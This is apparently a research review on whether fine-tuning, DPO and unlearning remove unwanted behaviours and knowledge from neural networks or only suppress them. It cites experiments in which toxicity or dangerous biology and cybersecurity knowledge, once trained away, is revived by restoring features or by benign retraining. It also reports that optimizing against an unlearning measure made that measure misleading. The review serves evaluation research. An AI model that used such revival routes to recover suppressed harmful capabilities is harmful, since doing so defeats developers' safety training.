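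Enamel gives some of the clearest evidence that a trait can disappear before most of the genes behind it decay. In *Molecular Decay of the Tooth Gene Enamelin (ENAM)*, Meredith, Gatesy and colleagues (2009) sequenced most of the gene for enamelin, a protein that mammals need to make enamel, in 20 species without teeth or without enamel. The gene was broken in all of them. In baleen whales, however, no disabling mutation was shared by every species, although fossils suggest that their common ancestor was already toothless. The most likely explanation is that the ancestor lost its teeth while the gene was still largely intact, and the gene later broke separately in each lineage. The nine-banded armadillo also has no enamel, yet three of its four main enamel genes show no disabling mutation.

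### How long a silenced gene can be restored

Once a gene no longer affects survival, selection stops removing the mutations that damage it. In 1994, Marshall, Raff and Raff estimated how long such a gene could still be switched back on. As Meredith and colleagues describe the result, a gene of 500 to 2,000 letters has a significant chance of being reactivated after 0.5 to 6 million years, but recovery is highly improbable after more than 10 million years.

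The estimate depends on the rate at which single letters change, the chance f that a change is harmless, and the rate of *frameshifts*, insertions or deletions that garble everything after them. If a gene of 3,000 letters gains about one changed letter per million years, as in the slowly mutating baleen whales, and f is 0.7, then the chance that all ten changes after ten million years were harmless is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. Meredith and colleagues also counted frameshifts and got 1.4%. At the fastest rates they considered, such a gene has practically no chance of lasting one million years. They found no compelling case of a mammal that regained enamel after the gene had decayed, which fits the 1994 estimate.

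One human gene may have recovered despite these odds. In *Death and Resurrection of the Human IRGM Gene*, Bekpen, Marques-Bonet and colleagues (2009) studied a gene that helps mammals fight infections inside their cells. A piece of mobile DNA disabled it in an ancestor of monkeys and apes about 40 million years ago. Roughly 20 million years later, in an ancestor of humans and great apes, a virus that had inserted itself nearby provided a new switch for the gene, and two small mutations made it readable again. The human gene might still do nothing, but Bekpen and colleagues think this unlikely because variants of it are linked to Crohn's disease. A later review, *From Genomic Fossils to Functional Elements*, presents the recovery as established. The recovery is only partial, since the restored protein is less than half the size of the intact version in mouse lemurs. One recovery among many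 dead genes is also consistent with a low probability of recovery.

Shorter stretches of DNA are much more likely to escape harm. At the same slow mutation rate, and leaving out frameshifts, a stretch of 100 letters has about a 70% chance of escaping harm for 30 million years. Many of the switches that turn genes on are shorter than that, and Forni and colleagues report that such switches can stay restorable for tens of millions of years.

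### Why some machinery lasts and some goes quickly

Luck does not explain the reported returns after much longer gaps. One group of frogs regained teeth in the lower jaw after about 200 million years, but frogs had used the same genes for teeth in the upper jaw all along. Stick insects may have regained wings in a similar way, since other parts of their bodies use the genes for building wings. *A second view on the evolution of flight* adds the case of ants, whose winged and wingless castes develop from the same genes. Wing development stops at different points in the wingless castes of different species, and removing the interruption might easily bring the wings back. Similarly, a useful task in the previous section kept restoring a penalized circuit because the task needed the same signal.

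A trait can also seem lost when it appears only under certain conditions. Biologists believed that most parasitic wasps had lost the ability to make fat more than 200 million years ago, since they get it from their hosts. But Forni and colleagues report that one species switches fat production off in fatty hosts and on in lean ones.

Evolution sometimes deletes the machinery behind a trait quickly. In Mexican cavefish, the genes behind disadvantageous traits such as eyes show signs that selection favored mutations that broke them. In species that have stopped producing males, the genes for male traits decay more slowly, because keeping them does little harm and only chance mutations damage them. The speed of loss therefore depends on whether carrying the machinery is itself harmful, apart from the harm done by the trait.

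An ordinary penalty on a network's outputs does not penalize an idle circuit in this way. Gradient descent also has no close equivalent of mutation, which damages genes whether or not the organism uses them, although many training runs slowly shrink every weight. Evolution takes far longer than training to stop a behavior, but given enough time it can also erase the unused genes behind that behavior.

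## What remains inside a network after a behavior has been trained away?

Researchers can study what remains after training stops a behavior by comparing the network's weights and activations from before and after the training. In most of the cases they have examined, much of the original computation was still there. It disappeared or nearly disappeared mainly when the training method rebuilt part of the network from scratch or when the old signal interfered with other tasks.

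### A wrapper around an old ability

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to count letters. In the main experiment, a model first learned to count the a's, b's or c's in a string, and in some runs, nearly all of the training examples involved counting a's. Fine-tuning then taught it to count b's. Sometimes every fine-tuning string had one more b than a, so the model could find the answer by counting the a's and adding one.

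After such fine-tuning, the model failed when asked to count a's. But if the fine-tuning had used small steps, deleting 5 to 15 well-chosen neurons restored the old ability and made the model worse at the new task. Jain and colleagues call the deleted part a *wrapper*, a small change on top of an old ability that alters the model's output. They also trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a feature from a network's internal activity. In most of the fine-tuned models, probes could predict the number of a's about as well as in the original.

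Unsurprisingly, the old count survived when the new answer depended on it. In an earlier worked example, a penalized circuit survived because a useful task relied on it. Jain and colleagues also built some models by writing the counting program directly into the weights, which made it easy to see which letters each model used. After fine-tuning, these models still looked up the a's, unless the training steps were larger and the data did not offer the shortcut.

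In a further experiment, Jain and colleagues studied something closer to a tendency. They took models that had learned to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, and fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They compared these models with a control network that had never been trained on a story with a twist. With small training steps, none of the three fine-tuning methods removed a meaningful amount of the information about twists that probes could read. With larger steps, the result was similar but weaker. However, models trained with two of the methods still put a twist in 31–69% of their stories. Only the third method brought the rate down to the control network's 12%, so only its result is evidence of what remains after a behavior has stopped.

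### How GPT-2 became less toxic

Toxic language is a clearer case of a tendency. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied it in GPT-2 medium, an early language model with 24 layers and 4,096 neurons in each. For every word it processes, this model keeps a running list of 1,024 numbers, x, and each layer adds something to the list. At the end, the list determines the probability of each possible next word. A neuron has a *key vector* k and a *value vector* v, and it adds

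m · v, where m = σ(k · x)

to the list. The function σ makes m large when x points in the same direction as k, and keeps it near zero when x points the other way. The key therefore determines when a neuron is active, and the value determines which words it promotes.

Lee and colleagues trained a probe to tell toxic comments from ordinary ones, then picked out the 128 value vectors that were closest to the probe's direction. Many of them promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting a multiple of one of these vectors from the model's last layer cut its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies. This is evidence that these vectors help produce toxic text.

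The researchers then trained the model with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the value vectors that promoted swear words barely changed. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction.

The score fell because many tiny changes added up:

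1. Training slightly shifted the value vectors of a large number of neurons in the earlier layers.
2. Most of these neurons were inactive on the toxic prompts, but an inactive neuron in GPT-2 has an activation slightly below zero, not exactly zero.
3. Each neuron therefore added its shift multiplied by a small negative number, which reversed the shift's direction.
4. Together, the reversed shifts moved x away from the keys of the toxic neurons.
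5. The toxic neurons became less active and added less of their value vectors, which were still in place.

When Lee and colleagues made seven of the toxic neurons respond more strongly to their inputs, the score went back up to 0.458, about where it had started.

Lee later took part in a reanalysis that corrected this account, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested how much of the drop in toxicity came from the toxic neurons becoming less active. They took the original model and set only those neurons to their average activations after DPO. If the neurons' lower activity were the main cause, this should have reproduced most of the drop. With the 256 most toxic neurons, it reproduced 24% of the drop in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

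Most of DPO's reduction in toxicity came from small shifts in activation across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons shifted in a way that reduced toxicity and the rest in a way that increased it, for a net reduction. Those that reduced it included many neurons that became more active and whose value vectors point away from toxic words. Setting all the toxicity-reducing neurons to their activations after DPO reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, or more.

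The reanalysis confirms that the value vectors barely change. In GPT-2 medium, about 57,500 of 98,304 neurons pushed toward less toxicity. This resembles the earlier example with a hundred suppressors, where training hardly changed the circuit that produced the behavior. Yang, Sondej and colleagues conclude that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" after such training.

This may be partly a feature of DPO, which penalizes a model for drifting from its original behavior; Lee and colleagues suspect that this penalty made the changes so small and widespread. High similarity between old and new weights is also weaker evidence than it seems that the original computations survived. Changes that left the similarity at 0.99 or above were enough to halve the toxicity score, so in principle they could also have disabled a computation.

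### Networks whose weights are readable

Comparing weights is more informative if the researcher knows what each weight does. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks simple enough to interpret this way. Each network learned a logical formula that is true if any of its several clauses is true. A typical clause is true if four particular inputs are all on. After training, the first layer's weights show which neurons detect which clause.

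Kodama and colleagues then made the networks stop recognizing one clause while still recognizing the others. They used three methods:

- *Gradient ascent* runs training in reverse, raising the loss on examples of the unwanted clause.
- The *task vector* method fine-tunes a copy of the network to be better at the unwanted clause, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.
- *Distillation* trains a second network to imitate the first, using only examples without the unwanted clause.

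The cosine distance between the old and new clause weights is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when their directions are unrelated. It was at most 0.002 after gradient ascent and at most 0.017 after the task vector method. After either method, the network no longer reported the clause, but the weights that detected it were nearly unchanged. After distillation, the distance was about 1.

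Further training on the other clauses often brought the lost clause back after gradient ascent or the task vector method, but never after distillation. This is better evidence of removal than a distance of 1, which does not prove it. A new network may use different neurons for the same clause, so its weights could look unrelated to the old ones even if it had learned everything the old network had learned.

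### Neurons that work against an answer

Nobody can read the weights of a large language model this easily, but researchers can estimate how much each neuron contributes to an answer. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, multiplied each neuron's activation h by the gradient of the answer's probability P:

A = h · ∂P/∂h

A neuron with a positive A supports the answer, and one with a negative A works against it. The positive contributions should shrink if unlearning removed the knowledge, whereas new negative contributions should appear if it hid the knowledge.

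Researchers applied several common unlearning methods to facts about celebrities, such as their country of origin, in the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model. For most methods, neurons' negative contributions to the answer grew much more than their positive contributions shrank. The neurons that worked against the answer were mainly in the parts of the network that determine which earlier words each word draws on. Unlearning apparently cut the link between a name and the facts about that person but left much of the support for those facts in place.

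But in a choice between two answers, the measure scales every contribution by P(1 − P). If P falls from 0.95 to 0.3, all contributions grow more than fourfold even if every neuron affects the balance between the answers as before. This change of scale could account for some of the growth in negative contributions, and it would hide some of the decline in positive ones.

Yang, Kim and colleagues also made a measurement that avoids this problem. They converted the activity of intermediate layers directly into word probabilities and checked whether the right answer scored higher than a random wrong one. If the layers carried no information about the answer, the right one would score higher half of the time. After one standard unlearning method, it scored higher only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27. Scoring the right answer lower this consistently requires information about which answer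 is right. That information may not be what the network originally learned, because the unlearning examples also contained the answers, and training could have stored them again as answers to avoid. When the researchers added a penalty on the growth of negative contributions, the rate returned to about 50%.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons before and after unlearning in publicly available models that others had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity material. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

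### Putting the missing features back

Researchers can also look for surviving features by restoring them, as in *Suppression or Deletion*, the study of 12 unlearning methods in image classifiers. They showed the same picture to the original network and the unlearned one, then changed the value of each feature associated with the forgotten class to

unlearned value + α · (original value − unlearned value)

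Setting α to 1 would restore the original value. The study set it to 10, so a feature with a value of 2 in the original network and 0 in the unlearned one would become 20.

The chosen features mattered in the original network. Removing the bird features from a classifier that recognized ten kinds of object lowered its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 percentage points and left the other classes almost unaffected. Restoring these features in a network that had learned to give birds random labels raised accuracy from 0% to 100% at all three layers tested.

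But one of the 12 methods was nearly a control, and restoration worked there too. The researchers took a network with general training on a large image collection and fine-tuned it on the nine classes other than birds. It recognized 0% of birds before restoration and 96–99.6% afterward. The study's explanation is that general training had already created features for birds, which is plausible. However, this network had presumably never learned to connect those features with the label "bird", so there was no old connection for restoration to uncover. The restored values came from a network that had recognized the bird in the same picture, and the procedure amplified the difference tenfold, so restoration may have supplied the answer instead of revealing one already in the network.

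A failed restoration is also hard to interpret. The method that reset some of the network's layers stayed at 0% in every test, which counts as deletion in the study. However, if the reset layers come after the restored features, the features might still be present but have no effect because the reset layers cannot use them.

### When restoring one number is enough

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, used a toy network in which they knew exactly how each feature contributed. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them, so the features have to share those numbers. In the main experiment, features A and B used the same direction with opposite signs, so deleting B's direction also deleted A's.

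The researchers trained the network to stop reporting B while keeping the compression step fixed. They then restored a single number, the bias of B's output, which works like the threshold in the earlier flattery unit example. To judge recovery, they measured how often an input with B scored higher than an input without it, where guessing would give 0.5. This rate was about 0.85 before suppression, 0.505 after suppression and 0.815 once the bias was restored. Recovery was still incomplete. With the threshold set to give about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected only 36% of the inputs that contained B.

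They also tried replacing B's blocked signal with its absolute value. This made B's output larger, but the output was largest when B was absent and A was present, and the detection score fell to 0.159. A test that checked only whether the output had come back would have mistaken this for recovery. The same could happen with a tendency such as flattery. If a change makes a corrected model flatter people again, researchers should also check whether it does so in the situations where it used to or flatters everyone.

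Restoring the bias did much less in a deeper network, where the score reached only 0.538. When training could also change the compression step, B's signal shrank to about 1% of its original strength, and restoring the bias did nothing (the score was 0.501).

The pressure to shrink the signal came from the other features. When Samanta and colleagues trained only the 15 other outputs, B's signal almost vanished, although nothing penalized B's own output. When they did the same with B absent from the inputs, the signal kept its full strength. For a simplified version of the network, they proved that an idle signal v adds

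(σ² / n) · vᵀHv

to the loss on the other outputs. Here σ² is the variance of the feature, n is the number of outputs, and H measures how strongly the other outputs react to each direction of the signal. Any part of the signal that disturbs the other outputs costs something, and training shrinks it. A part that does not disturb them costs nothing and stays.

This is some of the best support for Pope and Belrose's prediction that other training will remove an unused circuit. For that to happen, the signal has to interfere with something useful, which is less likely in a network with spare capacity, and the feature has to keep appearing in the training data. Without B in the inputs, there was nothing to interfere.

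### What probes can find and miss

A successful probe shows that a network's activity contains certain information, but not that the network uses it. This matters especially for tendencies, because good and bad behavior often rely on the same representations. A probe for toxic language would probably work on any capable model, since even a polite one has to recognize insults. Such a probe is evidence of a residual circuit only if it recovers more information from the corrected model than from a control network. Jain and colleagues therefore needed a control model whose training data contained no plot twists.

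Probes can also miss information that is still there. After B's signal had shrunk in the toy network, a linear probe, which only adds up activations with fixed weights, scored 0.511. A more flexible probe built from decision trees scored 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. The information had survived, but so faintly that adding a small amount of random noise to the activations lowered the tree-based probe's score to 0.502. Whether this counts as removal depends on whether anything could still use the information, which a probe cannot show.

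### Does a behavior have parts of its own?

Looking for the remains of a behavior makes most sense if the behavior had its own separate parts in the network. Many researchers have doubted that behaviors do, because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons, much as A and B shared a direction in the toy network. If a tendency shares its neurons with unrelated abilities, it may be impossible to delete those neurons without damaging the abilities.

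In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. The essay traces much of the confusion to the design of one early image classifier, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. With ordinary design improvements and the same training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. The essay describes this as a working hypothesis.

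Two other papers support parts of this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that tracing a computation through neurons gives as compact a description as using sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had adopted because neurons seemed too tangled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that neurons are mostly inactive, easy to describe briefly, and predictable.

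Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, explain how a neuron can respond to unrelated things and still serve one function. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the fourth Gospel, the Gospel of John. In both cases it promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

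A neuron with a single function can still contribute to many behaviors. Deleting the "John" neuron to make a model forget the password cracker John the Ripper would also affect its answers about the Gospel of John. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these generally represent related concepts. Larger models also use more neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold.

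If tendencies resemble facts in this respect, they consist of many parts that have clear jobs but also serve other behaviors. A control network would therefore contain most of those parts too. Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning tends to reuse neurons' existing functions, and the models they examined included some that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Finding a swear-word neuron in a corrected model is therefore weak evidence that the model's toxicity was only suppressed. The evidence would be stronger if the corrected model still had the connections that once activated this neuron in ordinary conversation and a control network lacked them.

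## Is a trained-away behavior relearned faster than a new one?

Inspecting a network can show what remains of a trained-away behavior, but not how easily the behavior could return. In relearning experiments, researchers test this by training the network on examples of the behavior and measuring how quickly it comes back. If much of the original computation is still there, the network should need less training than one learning the behavior for the first time.

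### Savings

In *Memory* (1885), the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used relearning to study his own memory. He memorized lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then memorized the same lists again. *Savings* are the share of the original learning time that he no longer needed. They were about 58% after 20 minutes, 34% after a day, and 21% after a month. Savings could reveal traces of a list that he could no longer recite.

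For a neural network, the same measure is

S = 1 − (steps to relearn) / (steps for a control network to learn)

Suppose a corrected model needs 40 training steps before it flatters users in half of the test conversations. What this shows depends on how many steps a control network needs to reach the same point. If the control needs 200 steps, S is 0.8, and most of the learning was already done. If it needs 50, S is 0.2. If it also needs 40, S is zero, and the tendency counts as removed.

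Ebbinghaus could compare how fast he relearned something with how fast he first learned it. This comparison works less well for a language model, which may be much more capable when developers correct a habit than when it first acquired the habit, and so might learn any new habit quickly. The model should instead be compared with a control network that is equally capable, starts from the same rate of the behavior, and receives the same training.

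### Retraining on some items can revive others

Relearning can also bring back things that the retraining leaves out. In *Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines* (1986), Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski trained a small network to connect written words with meanings, then damaged it by adding random noise to its weights. The network relearned the words faster than it had first learned them. When they retrained it on most of the words, it also improved on the few they had left out.

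Hinton and David Plaut found a similar effect without deliberate damage in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987). Their network learned one set of associations, then a second set that interfered with the first. Rehearsing a few of the old associations also improved its recall of the rest. Each connection had a slow weight for lasting knowledge and a fast weight that faded by itself. During rehearsal, the fast weights temporarily canceled the changes that learning the second set had made to the slow weights.

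A single unit is enough to show why this happens. Suppose its output is w·x, the weighted sum of its inputs, and its old weights gave the right answer for every item. Something then shifts the weights by d, so the error on an item with inputs x is d·x. A small step of gradient descent on item 1, with step size η, reduces half the squared error on item 2 by about

η · (d·x₁) · (d·x₂) · (x₁·x₂)

If the inputs are random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, this averages η times the squared length of d, which is always positive. Relearning item 1 therefore tends to help with item 2, because the same shift caused both errors. A control network that never learned the items has no such common cause, so if the right answers are random, its errors on the two items are unrelated and learning one doesn't help with the other on average.

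Likewise, the flattery unit's raised threshold blocks flattery in every conversation, so training that lowers it for one conversation lowers it for all of them. But if training had blocked each item through a different weight, relearning one item would not restore the others.

### Testing on facts left out of the retraining

If researchers train a model on facts it has supposedly lost and the model then knows them, they may simply have taught it those facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment that avoids this problem:

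1. Choose facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another.
2. Apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

One set of facts consisted of events and their years. Relearning that Juan Carlos became king of Spain in 1975 does not reveal when the arcade game Pac-Man came out. If the retrained model gets Pac-Man's year right, the answer must still have been in the weights, because the retraining did not supply it.

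Deeb and Roger used an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model and three unlearning methods. One raised the loss on the unwanted facts while training on other text, another scrambled the model's internal activity, and the third trained the model on wrong answers. They retrained on 628 multiple-choice questions, tested on 157 others, and calculated a recovery rate:

R = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

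For knowledge from *pretraining*, the model's first long training on general text, R was at least 88% with every method that left the model's other abilities largely intact. Much stronger unlearning of the events and years with the scrambling method did not prevent recovery either, even when it reduced accuracy on other questions to 25%.

These rates somewhat overstate how much knowledge survived, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the questions have four options and the original model scores 65% (an invented figure), a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%, which is a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% then means that the model regained about 80% of the original accuracy above guessing.

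The results were different for knowledge added after pretraining. Deeb and Roger invented names with random birth years, taught them to the model by fine-tuning, and then applied the same unlearning methods. Most of the answers came back after the scrambling method, but the recovery rate was below 35% after the other two. They also retrained a model that had never been trained on the birth years, and it answered at most 31.2% of the test questions correctly. If the original model answered nearly all of them correctly, a recovery rate below 35% is close to what a model with no knowledge of the birth years would achieve.

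Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. If so, experiments on recently added knowledge make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining. The same might be true of tendencies that researchers add to a model in order to study how to remove them.

This design can also miss suppression. If training hides each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts won't reveal the others. To see how serious this problem is, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the facts had survived. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of the birthdays and keep giving the others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought it back to 83% on the rest. The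 test therefore detected the suppression even though the model had learned to hide only some people's birthdays.

The facts also have to be separate. In an earlier version of the experiment, a few of the invented names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining seemed to recover the unlearned birthdays. After Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, most of this recovery disappeared for two of the three methods.

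### Reviving knowledge with loosely related text

Retraining can restore unlearned material even when the retraining text is of a different kind. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, had a model memorize passages from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearn them. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely its continuations matched the novel, the model scored 0.84 before unlearning and 0.19 after one common unlearning method. Training on general facts about the main characters, with no text from the novel, raised the score to 0.78. Training on the same facts did not help a model that had never memorized the passages, which scored 0.145 before and 0.141 after.

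They also tested a model that had unlearned dangerous biological and cybersecurity knowledge. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 10. The average grade fell from 5.9 to 1.3 after unlearning, then rose to 6.2 after training on general background text that did not contain the answers. For this experiment, they did not report a control network without the dangerous knowledge.

A smaller experiment suggests how retraining on related text can bring back unlearned text. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", then made it unlearn the lists. They retrained it on the same lists, cut off just after "Anthony", so that "Mark" never appeared as the next word. The model still began to produce "Mark" again. If the pair had occurred seven times in each original list, the model produced it in 100% of tests after 17 steps. With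 three occurrences the rate was 23%, and with one it was 0%. Unlearning had made both names less likely but left a strong link between them, so restoring the first name also restored the second.

This suggests that related subject matter revives lost knowledge, and an earlier benchmark seemed to confirm it by finding that closely related text worked best. Most of that advantage disappeared when Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, trained the model for the same number of steps on every set of text and took the best score during training. The benchmark's sets differed in size, so the model had trained for more steps on some than on others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when the researchers measured it. In the Harry Potter test, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

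They then compared subject matter with sentence structure. A model had learned about 200 invented authors and unlearned ten of them. The test questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors. Another contained questions in the same form as the test questions, but about different authors. To measure how similar two sentences are in form, they used

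similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

Similarity to the test questions averaged 0.45 for the questions in the same form and 0.23 for those about the same authors. Training on the questions in the same form consistently brought back more names. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, it brought names back within a few updates, while training on the questions about the same authors brought back none.

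This probably happened because unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrase at the start of each answer, such as "The full name of the author is", and had affected the names less. Any questions that restored the phrase also let the model produce the names again. When Yoon and colleagues reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, it had to act on the names themselves, and after 50 unlearning steps the names no longer came back.

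This changes the explanation for the revival, but not the conclusion that the names had survived. A control network that had never seen the ten authors named none of them after up to 47 steps on either retraining set. Some of the questions about the same authors gave a name and asked for the birthplace, but the control did not learn from them to give the name when asked about the birthplace.

If the same holds for tendencies, training on harmless data could revive a tendency when the data resembles the old bad replies in form. Yoon and colleagues also used DPO, the method that made GPT-2 less toxic, to train models to refuse to answer. The knowledge hidden by the refusals came back far more easily than it did after unlearning.

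### When forgetting cannot be reversed

Relearning sometimes fails because unlearning has damaged the whole network. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) distinguish forgetting that further training can reverse from forgetting that it cannot, and *catastrophic* forgetting, which harms the model's other knowledge, from forgetting that leaves it intact. In one experiment, they applied 100 successive requests to unlearn research abstracts or computer code to a model with 6 billion weights, then retrained it on all the unlearned text. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9% on the text it would unlearn and 65.5% on text it was supposed to keep.

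| Step size during unlearning | Unlearned text, after unlearning | Unlearned text, after retraining | Kept text, after unlearning | Kept text, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The recovery on the unlearned text is weak evidence of suppression, because the retraining used that same text. Accuracy even ended slightly above its original level, which suggests that the retraining taught the model something. The recovery on the kept text is stronger evidence, because accuracy returned almost to its original level even though the retraining did not include that text. The model had probably lost access to most of the knowledge it needed for the kept text, rather than the knowledge itself.

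With the largest step size, the model could not learn the text even when trained on it directly. This is irreversible, but it isn't removal as defined here, because a healthy control network could presumably learn the text. The savings S would be negative.

Developers want forgetting that is irreversible and leaves everything else intact. Xu and colleagues did not find this in their main experiments, where retraining on as little as 10% of the unlearned text restored performance. They came closer with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the unlearned text fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and retraining on some of the kept text raised it to only 46.9%. Accuracy on the kept text fell from 65.5% to 55.9% and then recovered to 58.3%. They call this forgetting only "seemingly" irreversible. The retraining was also milder than in the main experiments because it used no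 unlearned text.

### Forecasting which models will relapse

Researchers could avoid retraining a network to test for relapse if they could predict it by inspecting the network. Xu and colleagues found that the models that could not recover had shown much larger changes in their internal activity before retraining. In the experiment above, the average change was about 133 with the largest step size and 10 to 12 with the smaller ones. This measure identifies models that unlearning has badly damaged, but not necessarily those that have lost only the target knowledge.

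Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined 398 publicly available models that had unlearned a group of invented authors. They translated the activity of middle and later layers into words and checked whether an unlearned author's name was among the ten strongest candidates, using only questions to which the model did not give the name. If A is the share of questions for which it was, the score is

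(A − A of the control network) / (A of the original model − A of the control network)

A score of 0 means the name is no more accessible than in a network that never learned about the author, and a score of 1 means it is as accessible as before unlearning. The median score was 0.69, and in 85% of the models the names were more accessible than in the control.

The researchers then retrained a sample of these models on some of the unlearned authors and tested them on others. They gave the control the same retraining and subtracted its gains. Models with higher scores recovered in fewer steps, with a rank correlation of −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. The score correlated more weakly with how much a model recovered beyond the control (0.35), and more weakly still among models that had passed a standard test of forgetting (0.18). Developers most need a forecast for the models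 that pass, because those are the ones they might release, but the score is less useful for that group.

The score did not predict which facts would return. Given one fact that came back and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 50% of the time, which is chance. The best of the other measures reached 58%. Song and colleagues think this is because unlearning mostly blocks a route that many facts share. Retraining on a few facts would then reopen the route, and the details of the retraining would determine which others come back. This matches the single-unit example, where the shift d made relearning helpful on average but did not guarantee that any particular item would improve.

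Training a model to get a low score made the score misleading. When the researchers added a penalty for accessible names, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that came back after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. The penalty had made the names harder to detect with this measurement.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes judging unlearning by how slowly a network relearns, and uses this idea in a method that adds noise during unlearning. Such a method could slow relearning by removing the knowledge or just by making the network harder to train. Deeb and Roger tested a different method meant to resist fine-tuning. When they tried many training settings, retraining restored accuracy to about the level the original model reached. Slow relearning under one group of settings is therefore weak evidence of removal.

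### What fast relearning shows without a control

Testing a model on facts left out of the retraining does not always rule out reteaching. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about invented authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on other questions from the same collection, even though the model was released before the authors were invented. It must have learned patterns that the right answers shared. If the model had first learned and unlearned these facts, the same improvement would have looked like revived knowledge.

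Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, tried to restore a class that an image classifier had been made to forget, adjusting only the last layer and using no real images. This worked on networks from several unlearning methods, but networks from only some of those methods did better than a control network that had never seen the class. For the other methods, successful recovery was not evidence that anything specific to the class had remained in the network.

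The language-model experiments with control networks mostly test knowledge that researchers added by fine-tuning, such as invented authors, random birthdays and memorized passages. Deeb and Roger's recovery rates of 88% or more are for knowledge from pretraining, and a true control for that would require training a large model from scratch without the facts. Their results depend on the facts being independent of one another, which is plausible for the years of unrelated events but harder to establish for technical questions. To reduce the overlap, they cut a collection of 3,260 questions about biology and cybersecurity to 785.

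A control network matters even more for tendencies than for unrelated facts, such as the years Pac-Man came out and Juan Carlos became king, because a tendency learned in one setting can spread to others. A model that has never flattered anyone may well start praising bad business plans after being trained to praise bad poems. If a model whose flattery was trained away does the same, its old habit may have returned or it may have learned a new one. Researchers can tell these apart only by giving a control network the same training and checking whether it starts to flatter people as quickly and as widely.

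## Can more training, or different training, turn suppression into removal?

Relearning experiments usually test a network soon after its behavior has changed. If training continues past that point, the network may lose a computation it had only suppressed. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked this process in networks that had learned an artificial language, so the researchers knew every rule a network could forget.

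### Behavior changes long before the representation

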